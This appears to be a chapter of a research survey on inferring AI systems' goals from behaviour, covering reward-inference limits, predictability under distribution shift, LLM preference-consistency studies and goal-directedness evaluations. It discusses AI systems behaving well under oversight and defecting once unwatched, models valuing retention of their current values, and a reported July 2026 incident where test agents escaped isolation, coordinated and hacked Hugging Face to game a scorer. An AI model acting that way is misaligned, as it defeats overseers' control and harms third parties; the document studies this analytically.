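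Because AIXI's boundary between agent and environment fails for real systems, we cannot derive self-protection from reward maximisation alone. An agent might maximise reward and still have a model of the world in which its own computer plays no special part. This does not show that real systems won't protect themselves, because a system can know that it depends on its computer without any theory of embedded agency. For example, a language-model agent that has read the documentation for its server may represent its off switch accurately. Whether it does, and whether that affects its choices, depends on the particular system.

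The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma are relevant to a related prediction that an AI system might cooperate while people can punish it and turn against them once they no longer can. This plan resembles defecting in the last round, and it benefits the system only if the system can tell which round is the last. Against tit for tat in the 100-round game, defecting one round too early turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Uncertainty about when oversight ends could therefore sustain cooperation even in a system with ample memory. This effect would be weaker if the gain from the final defection were very large, because defecting early can then be better than risking a missed chance.

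## Whether a model fitted to behaviour predicts behaviour in new situations

A developer may fear that an AI system will turn against people once oversight ends. To predict whether it will, she can look for the goal that best explains its current choices, then work out what an agent with that goal would do without oversight. Several theorems limit what she can infer at each step.

### One policy, many goals

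Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent chooses optimally, or optimally apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is.

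Armstrong and Mindermann divide the agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so any failure to identify R is not due to a lack of data. Even then, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because for each one there is a planner that turns it into π.

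The can-collecting robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. The table gives four pairs of planner and reward function that produce this policy. The first three follow Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions, and the fourth is the explanation an engineer would probably give. The last column shows what the robot would do with each pair's reward function and a perfect planner.

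| Reading | Reward | Planner | With a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for searching on high or recharging on low, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Behaves as before |
| Anti-rational | −1 for searching on high or recharging on low, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Never searches on high or recharges on low |
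| No preferences | 0 for everything | Produces this policy whatever the reward | Could do anything |
| Can collector | Cans, minus a penalty for a dead battery | Looks ahead and weighs later cans | Behaves as before |

The rational reading works like the utility function that rewards an agent for whatever it does. All four readings predict the same actions as long as the robot keeps its present planner, so an observer can ignore the differences if she only wants to predict what it will do in the same office. The differences matter if she wants to help or improve the robot. On the anti-rational reading, for example, she would help it most by stopping it from searching.

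A helper that doesn't know the reward function can do very badly. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its shortfall in reward is at least half the largest possible.

Other limits on what behaviour reveals are less serious. The observer can't learn the scale of the rewards, but, as with utilities, the scale doesn't affect how the agent ranks outcomes. If she can't tell whether a rational robot values cans or a full battery, she can remove the cans and see what it does. If she doesn't know how rational the robot is, the same experiment only adds to the policy she has observed, and the longer policy can still be read as rational, anti-rational or indifferent.

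### Why simplicity does not pick out the right goal

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that the three odd readings are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

A short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program can build each of the odd pairs from the policy. If the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits to write down and these two steps add 100, each odd pair takes at most 10,100 bits.

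The pair that most people would consider right is probably longer. In one experiment, how much people offered for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy records what each person offers after seeing each number. A realistic pair must also record which offers are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the "reasonable" pair is longer, because defining "reasonable" precisely would already come close to solving the problem.

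They also show that you can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function R from its opposite, −R. If −p is the planner that works like p but treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward, then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and its program is longer by only two minus signs.

A critic could reply that even a few bits make a large difference, because the usual rule halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. If the two minus signs take ten bits, the rule favours the original pair by about a thousand to one. But which pair is shorter depends on how the programming language records values. The reversed pair might be shorter in a language that records how bad outcomes are instead of how good they are. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result depends on the language, since someone could design one in which the right pair has the shortest program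 of all. They claim it only for languages in which steps such as reversing a sign are short.

People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that no amount of observation could establish them. The assumptions still vary somewhat between people. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries, the respondents disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

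### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

An observer who knows what a system values may still be unable to predict its behaviour, because she doesn't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much she can infer in this case. They assume that the system chooses as if it were using a structural causal model. In such a model, a rule for each variable computes its value from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention, such as giving every patient a drug, replaces one of these rules with a fixed value.

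They also assume that the system is *grounded* in its training environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision there are correct. The observer sees its decisions, what follows from them, and its utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The *preference gap* between two decisions d and d* in a new environment is

Δ = E[Y | do(σ, d), c] − E[Y | do(σ, d*), c],

where σ is the change in the environment, c is the information the system has when it decides, and E is the average according to the system's own causal model. If Δ is positive in every causal model that fits the data, the observer can be sure that the system won't choose d*. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if she can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

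Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects recovery. One causal model that fits the data has five equally common types of patient.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure level | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
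| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of these patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the system prescribes treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. In the training data, 40% of patients were already at that level. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. The observer has no data on how the other 60% would respond to the treatments at level 1, and she doesn't know what the system believes about it.

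The system may believe that all of the other 60% would recover with treatment 1 and none with treatment 0. The expected recovery rates are then 100% and 20%, a preference gap of 0.8 in favour of treatment 1. If it believes that none would recover with treatment 1 and all would with treatment 0, the rates are 40% and 80%, and the gap is −0.4. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree exactly about the training environment but would lead a system to prescribe different treatments to the new patients.

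The observer could predict more if more of the training patients had resembled the new ones. If a share q of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates at that level, the smallest possible gap would be 0.5q − (1 − q). She could rule out treatment 0 when q is more than two thirds, because the gap would then have to be positive. For interventions of this kind, the condition that Bellot and colleagues derive is exact. Whenever it fails, some causal model fits all the data and reverses the preference, so further analysis of the same data would not help. Data from other environments in which the system is grounded can narrow the range of possible gaps.

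### Changes that leave nothing to predict

Sometimes the observer knows that the environment will change but not how, as when a system moves to a hospital whose patients differ in some unspecified way. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows only which variables' rules will change, its past behaviour rules out no value of the gap between −1 and 1, whatever the data.

The next table gives the lowest possible gap in favour of each treatment under different assumptions. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's figure is above zero. None of the figures is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment under any of these assumptions.

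| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A drug sets blood pressure to level 1, and the system's beliefs about training are exact | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same drug, but those beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same drug, but the system has its own idea of health, which agrees with real recovery at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers | −0.64 | −0.82 |
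| 90% of new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure will change in some unspecified way | −1 | −1 |

The figures for the 90% case apply to patients at level 1. They may be too pessimistic, because Bellot and colleagues did not show that these figures are the best possible. The case where the system has its own idea of health connects their work with Armstrong and Mindermann's. If the observer can't assume any link between the utility she sees and what the system values, the gap is again unconstrained.

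These are all worst-case figures. An observer who assumes that the system expects the other 60% of patients to respond like the 40% it saw at level 1 may well be right, but the system's behaviour supports that assumption no better than the alternatives.

Some beliefs are hard to infer even without a change of environment. On one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the system believes she would have done equally well in another group. If 60% of her group recover, the system might believe that being in the other group would have changed that rate by anything from −60 to +40 percentage points. This range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the system means to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

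### What a general agent has to know

Success at many different tasks limits what beliefs a system can have. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) derives a world model from a policy and the goals it serves.

Their agent can be told to follow a sequence of steps or to choose between several sequences. Suppose a robot has a key that opens a stiff door on 70% of attempts. We tell it either to turn left and then have the door open on at most r of the next ten attempts, or to turn right and have it open on more than r of them. An optimal robot chooses the task it is more likely to complete. If r is 6, the left-hand task has a 35% chance of success, so the robot turns right. If r is 7, the chance is 62%, so it turns left.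 Someone who knows only the value of r at which the robot switches can infer that the key works between 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 attempts, they can narrow this to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

The general theorem doesn't require an optimal agent. Suppose that on every task with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can use the agent's choices to compute an estimate P̂ such that

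|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For tasks of 100 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 when the probability is 0.7. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can be good at long tasks and still be badly wrong about rare events.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model in this sense. For example, a robot choosing between two keys has to know which is more likely to open the door, but not how often either one works. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the size of these probabilities can be inferred from the policy of an optimal one-step agent.

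They also tested their method in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some tasks, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer tasks.

The original theorem covers agents that never randomise and can always see what state they are in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, provided δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always has at least half the best chance of success, so if δ were one half or more, it could meet the requirement without knowing anything.

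Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is odd. The tasks concern the real state of the world, so an agent that can see nothing may complete one by moving at random, without knowing it has done so. The agent needs to know the probabilities only to decide which task to attempt. If the tasks concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the world at all. The result might also fail if completing a task slowly counted for less than completing it quickly.

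These theorems narrow the range of beliefs an observer has to consider. For example, the account of sycophancy as rational behaviour under a wrong world model assumes that an assistant misjudges how often users approve of being corrected. An assistant that could reliably carry out long tasks involving users' approval would have to know that rate fairly accurately, so the account could not apply to it.

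But the theorems take the goals as given, so they do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They also leave open the question about the medical system, because they establish something close to the grounding that Bellot and colleagues assume, and both of the conflicting causal models are grounded. To know how patients would respond to a change in blood pressure, the system needs to know what causes what. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent has to learn a causal model if it can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues observe that adapting in this way takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Testing a system on many tasks in one hospital therefore cannot replace testing it across hospitals.

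### When the mathematics is the same

The anti-rational robot and the can collector at least have different planners and different rewards. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz describes two accounts of an imperfect agent that have the same mathematics but differ on what the agent prefers.

A diner has seen two dishes on a menu and slightly prefers the eggplant to the Xi'an noodles. She then notices a third, Lanzhou noodles, which she has always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and now leans towards the Xi'an noodles. Psychologists have found many such reversals, in which an inferior "decoy" draws people towards the option it resembles. The diner seems to break a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option can't reverse a preference between two others.

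On the *structural* account, which Aronowitz adapts from Andrew Howes and colleagues, the diner has fixed preferences but can learn them only from noisy samples, and the decoy gives her information about them. Suppose the values she places on dishes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and her best guesses are 0.55 for the eggplant and 0.5 for the Xi'an noodles. If she then finds that the noodles beat another dish picked at random, her estimate for them should rise to 0.67, so she switches to the dish she valued more all along.

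The *dispositional* account, which Aronowitz adapts from Thomas Icard, uses the same samples and the same calculation, but it identifies the diner's preferences with her tendency to draw such samples rather than with a fixed ranking behind them. On this account, she is like a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box stores the curve. Her preferences are also more complicated on this account, and they depend on the menu.

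She is rational in a different way on each account. On the structural account, her underlying preferences are consistent and she does as well as she can with limited access to them, but her choices don't always match them. On the dispositional account, her choices always reflect her preferences, but those preferences don't form a consistent ranking. The difference could matter to a friend ordering for her from the two-dish menu. On the structural account, the friend should order the noodles even though the diner would have picked the eggplant.

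Aronowitz doubts that the usual kinds of evidence can decide between the structural and dispositional accounts of preferences. Decision theory defines preferences by their role in producing choices, so it does not imply anything about where they are inside an agent. Finding an explicit, orderly ranking in the brain could count against the dispositional account, but failing to find one would not refute the structural account, because nobody has a criterion for what one would have to look like. Simplicity favours the structural account for someone whose choices hardly vary and the dispositional account for someone whose choices vary wildly, but most people are somewhere in between.

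Someone who agrees with Dennett could reply that there is no further fact to find, since both accounts predict the same choices. That answer is reasonable if only prediction matters, but less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know whether people are rational, or what they would want an assistant to do for them. Aronowitz thinks progress will need new principles that are partly normative, for example about efficiency or partial coherence. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about inferring rewards.

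### What has to be added to behaviour

The developer who worries about the end of oversight has a problem like that of the medical system's observer. Suppose that the system believed nobody was watching in 1% of training episodes, and that in all of those episodes behaving well earned full utility while behaving badly would have earned none. By the formula for the preference gap, the lowest possible gap in favour of behaving well without oversight is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. She could rule out bad behaviour from these data alone only if the system had believed it was unwatched in more than half of the episodes.

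The reason is that the unwatched episodes may have differed in other ways. Perhaps they were all easy tasks in which cheating could not help, and the system believes that it would help elsewhere. The developer can rule this out if she knows enough about the training. If she chose the unwatched episodes at random, and the system's causal model reflects this, then the results in those episodes show what it expects without oversight in general. The lowest possible gap then rises from −0.98 to 1, although the system's behaviour is the same. In the medical example, knowing that blood pressure was unrelated to any hidden factor would fix the gap at 0.5 in favour of treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of this kind can tighten the bounds.

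This solution still assumes that the system values the utility the developer recorded. She may need to look inside the system to check that. If she opens the can-collecting robot and finds that it calculates routes from stored values for cans, she can change those values and see whether its choices change. If they do, she can reject the interpretation that it has no preferences and would follow the same policy whatever the reward. Richens and colleagues note that examining a network's internal activity can also reveal knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show, for instance when it understands its environment but plans badly.

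Internal evidence needs interpreting too. Suppose the engineer finds a number attached to each action, and the robot always takes the action with the lowest number. She could call the numbers costs, which makes the robot rational, or rewards, which makes it anti-rational. Both descriptions fit the same circuit, so she needs some other reason to choose between them, such as evidence that training lowered the number for an action whenever the robot brought back cans.

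## Whether trained AI systems have the qualities the models assume

Anyone who infers a system's goal from its choices assumes the choices are consistent enough to have come from a goal. Researchers can check this for a language model by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and counting how often its answers conflict.

### Consistency across forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to reply with only "A" or "B". They presented pairs in both orders, sampled repeated answers, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

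They then sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for cyclic preferences. A model that chose each answer at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fewer cycles, and for the largest models the rate fell below 1%.

To find out whether a utility function could account for the answers, Mazeika and colleagues let the utility of each outcome vary randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

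P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If μ(x) is 1, μ(y) is 0 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted answers that the researchers had held back, and did so more accurately for larger models.

Other signs of expected utility grew stronger with model size. The utility larger models gave to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, even when the models had to judge the odds themselves, as with an election. Larger models also valued states more consistently as means to later states. They gave lower utility to futures in which their own values had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models resist such changes.

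These results are the best direct evidence for the convergence thesis. But a model can have a low rate of cycles even if it ranks many pairs at random. Suppose the outcomes are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100, and a model ranks two of them correctly if they are more than 8.5 points apart and at random otherwise. It would rank about one pair in six at random, yet only 1% of triples would be cyclic, because most triples contain at least two outcomes that are far apart.

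The method also can't detect gaps in a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that has to reply "A" or "B" can't decline to compare. Thornley's collector would also have named either the egg or the album if forced to choose. To find the gap, a researcher would have to add a dollar to one option and see whether the answers changed.

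### How much comes from the wording

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If a researcher averages its choices over both orders, it will seem to choose each option half the time, just as an indifferent model would. It will also never appear to violate transitivity, because indifference among all options is transitive. Mazeika and colleagues average this way to account for framing effects. This is reasonable if order merely adds a bias to an underlying preference, but the average doesn't show how large the bias was.

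*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this habit "position lock". In one small test, Anthropic's Opus chose between things like café names and colour pairings, and scored only 0.03 for the strength of its preferences. According to the paper, either indifference or position lock could explain this score. In another test, eight models answered the same 18 dilemmas in a second language, English. The probability of a given choice moved by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six answers reversed, but comparisons between the models changed little.

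Changing the labels on the options can also change a model's choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term rewards, varying the order of the options and the letters attached to them. At some time horizons, most models gave nearly the same answers when the letters changed. At others, several model families gave less stable answers, and the order of the options also affected the results. The paper argues that a model whose choice flips in this way "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form".

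That verdict may be too strict for close choices. A person who likes two soups almost equally may order whichever the waiter mentions first, yet firmly prefer either to a third. But some effects of wording are too large to explain this way. Blumer (2026) examined choices with no clear right answer in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, testing 29 features of the options, including their length, alphabetical order and sound. Models had strong and reproducible preferences about some of these features, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could radically change which options they preferred.

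So a model can give consistent answers to each version of a question, even though its answers differ between versions. A theorist could fit both sets of answers by letting utility depend on the wording, but the same move makes every behaviour rational. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found similar weaknesses in surveys of language models' cultural values. They tested whether the results were stable under changes to the survey, and whether a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicted agreement on others. They concluded that such surveys need systematic checks of this kind.

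### Repetitions on newer models

Researchers who repeat the original procedure on newer models get much the same result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted between 89% and 100% of the choices held back for testing, and 94% on average.

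*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six axioms of utility theory on choices between investment portfolios. On an index where 1 means no cycles in a model's preferences, scores ranged from 0.957, for the small Qwen 3 (8B), to 1.000, for Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's frontier models. The paper concludes that the models largely obey the axioms. One exception is that models with a clear preference between different portfolios did not always treat two identical ones alike, which would be odd for a rational investor.

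Harder comparisons produce less agreement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders. A model passes the easiest test if a single ranking of moral principles fits its more frequent choices. The models passed in 36 of 60 cases, and no model passed in all 12 sets. Even when a single ranking fitted, the models rarely followed it decisively.

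A language model might instead resemble the board of directors whose members each have a consistent ranking. If it used each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability two thirds. *Do large language models rank moral values?* found little evidence of such mixtures in moral choices, while *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several hidden rankings predict models' choices better than one. Whether models mix rankings may depend on the subject of the choice.

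*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used the same question as Mazeika and colleagues but varied the amount in one option across a series of tiers and held the other option fixed. A consistent chooser that prefers more of something should change its answer at most once as the amount rises. A model whose preferences rarely form cycles among very different outcomes could still fail this test, because several tiers may be almost exactly as good as the fixed option.

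Consistent answers would matter more if they predicted what a model does when it isn't asked to rank anything. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and compared the replies with the utilities they had fitted. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and, in its subtitle, calls the result a "utility-behavior gap". A ranking that fits 94% of forced choices may therefore be a poor predictor of what will motivate a model.

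### Systematic and random errors

If an ideal agent has the wrong goal, it fails in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether the failures of language models look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its results around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

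Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about safety. On all of these tasks, the random share of a model's error grew as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might have been because harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared a model's shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were still much more erratic, although about as accurate.

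As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more systematic, while their errors on the hardest questions became more random or stayed about the same, a trend that the paper describes as noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

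Error-incoherence can rise even as behaviour becomes less erratic. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A small model's answers average 106 with a standard deviation of 6, so its mean squared error is 36 + 36 = 72, and half of it is random. A larger model's answers average 102 with a standard deviation of 4, so its error is 4 + 16 = 20, and 80% of it is random. The larger model is less biased and less erratic, but its error-incoherence is higher. Averaging four of its answers would cut the variance from 16 to 4 and the random share to half. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers, but noted that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

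They conclude that future failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. This follows only if bias indicates a wrong goal and variance indicates the lack of one, and neither inference is reliable. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has a false belief rather than a wrong goal. A weak chess player who loses in a different way each time still wants to win every game. High variance shows that a system doesn't reliably achieve what an ideal agent with the same goal would, but this may be because it lacks skill.

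The tasks were also unlikely to reveal a wrong goal, because the developers' objective and the right answer coincided. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that if the training objective is faulty, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. They also argue that systems that optimise a fixed quantity are a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems, so we should not expect one without considerable effort. As with the power-seeking theorems, this count is informative only if training resembles a random draw. Developers routinely build systems that write grammatical English, though these are also a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems.

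### Using ability towards a given goal

A system may fail at a task because it can't do better or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model with what it could have achieved at its own level of ability. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result).

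A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. For a 9-centimetre block, a single measurement is typically off by 0.9 centimetres, and the average of nine measurements by 0.3. With five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. If a model measures well enough on its own to reach 17.3 but builds a tower of 16.8, its goal-directedness is its actual gain over the random tower divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.8/2.3, or 0.78.

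Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower using only those measurements. A prompt to "really go for it" helped, but performance still fell short of what the model's abilities allowed.

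The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, including one that measured whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait, but that trait may not be a lack of motivation. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring could be balancing two goals well instead of pursuing one badly. Under bounded optimality, stopping early would be correct if measuring took enough resources. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the resources each measurement takes and see whether the models measure less when it takes more.

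In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with the optimal policy for finding a goal square in a grid. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference, which suggests it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

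Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. A utility function that rewards only reaching the goal doesn't predict this. Adding a reward for keys doesn't fit well either, because the agent didn't pick up the key in the other 83% of runs. It may have learned that keys are usually worth having. When they examined the network's internal activity, they found a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. So the agent had something like the world model that ideal agents have, but an imprecise one.

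An agent can also pursue its task too single-mindedly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gave agents that operate a computer tasks in which carrying out the request would be unsafe, unreasonable or impossible. On average, the agents showed an intention to press on regardless in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%, and carried out the undesirable action in 38.9% of cases. An AI judge made these assessments and agreed with human judges about 94% of the time. Like the agents that measured too few blocks, these agents did the most obvious thing the instruction called for without checking whether it would achieve what the user wanted.

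The ideal agent also has its own goal, whereas these experiments supplied one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose which goals to practise. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using one solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly, and different runs of the same model behaved alike. Repeating the first solution that works looks like pursuing a fixed goal, but it is a poor strategy for an agent that could have learned to do more.

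### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

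Flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete in the required way, and these agents began looking for another way to get a passing score. METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 of the agents gave when they joined the attack, and most gave several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
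| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the test told them to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not show everything that led to its actions.

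The goal of passing the test explains much of this. About 60% of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. Shared infrastructure is the kind of instrumental goal that the power-seeking theorems describe, and here a narrow, temporary aim was enough to make agents want it. Yet many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting, whereas an optimal agent would have compared the attack's likely benefit with that of the alternatives.

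A goal of passing its own test also doesn't explain why an agent would help others to its own detriment. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs. Many volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may have given up little. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run has a 5% chance of letting 300 others pass. It loses 0.01 of a pass and the others gain 15 on average, so it should volunteer even if it values another agent's pass at a thousandth of its own. The sacrifices are therefore evidence that agents gave some weight to others, but little evidence of how much.

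The agents may have wanted as many of them as possible to pass, but they tended to prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and some volunteered only after others pressured them. They may instead have been following instructions, since a researcher told METR that training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Each of these goals fits some of the record, but no single fixed goal fits all of it unless we define the goal as doing whatever the agents did.

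Even an observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass would have predicted their behaviour poorly without knowing what they believed. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers that, as METR understands it, would have earned full marks. They did not submit these answers, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had produced them. Much of their effort over the following days, including the attack, went into trying to defeat this nonexistent check. Agents with the same goal and accurate beliefs could have submitted their answers and stopped.

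The agents also often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part and another limited what it did, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR tracked during the attack joined in. This doesn't look like the random failure that Hägele and colleagues expect from long tasks. But it doesn't clearly contradict them either, because their method compares independent attempts, and these agents were in constant contact, so one agent's discovery could redirect hundreds of others. The 90% figure is also not an estimate of what an agent would do on its own, because METR studied only agents that had joined the shared discussion, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

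### Which of the assumed qualities are present

Of the five assumptions that formal models share, *complete and stable preferences* have the most support. Capable AI models rank very different outcomes with few contradictions, as long as the wording stays the same. Researchers haven't yet measured whether these systems have the gaps that Thornley describes, because nearly every study forces a choice. They also haven't measured stability over time. Asking a model the same question 40 times in one day doesn't show whether it would give the same answer after a long conversation or several days of work.

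*One fixed goal* is partly present, mostly within a task. Agents can keep pursuing a goal that someone gives them, though they sometimes get distracted or slacken their effort. The studies do not establish that a model also has a goal of its own that persists from one user to the next, which predictions about resisting shutdown usually require. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models express a preference for keeping their values, which hints at such a goal, but the evidence is the models' answers to questions about imaginary futures.

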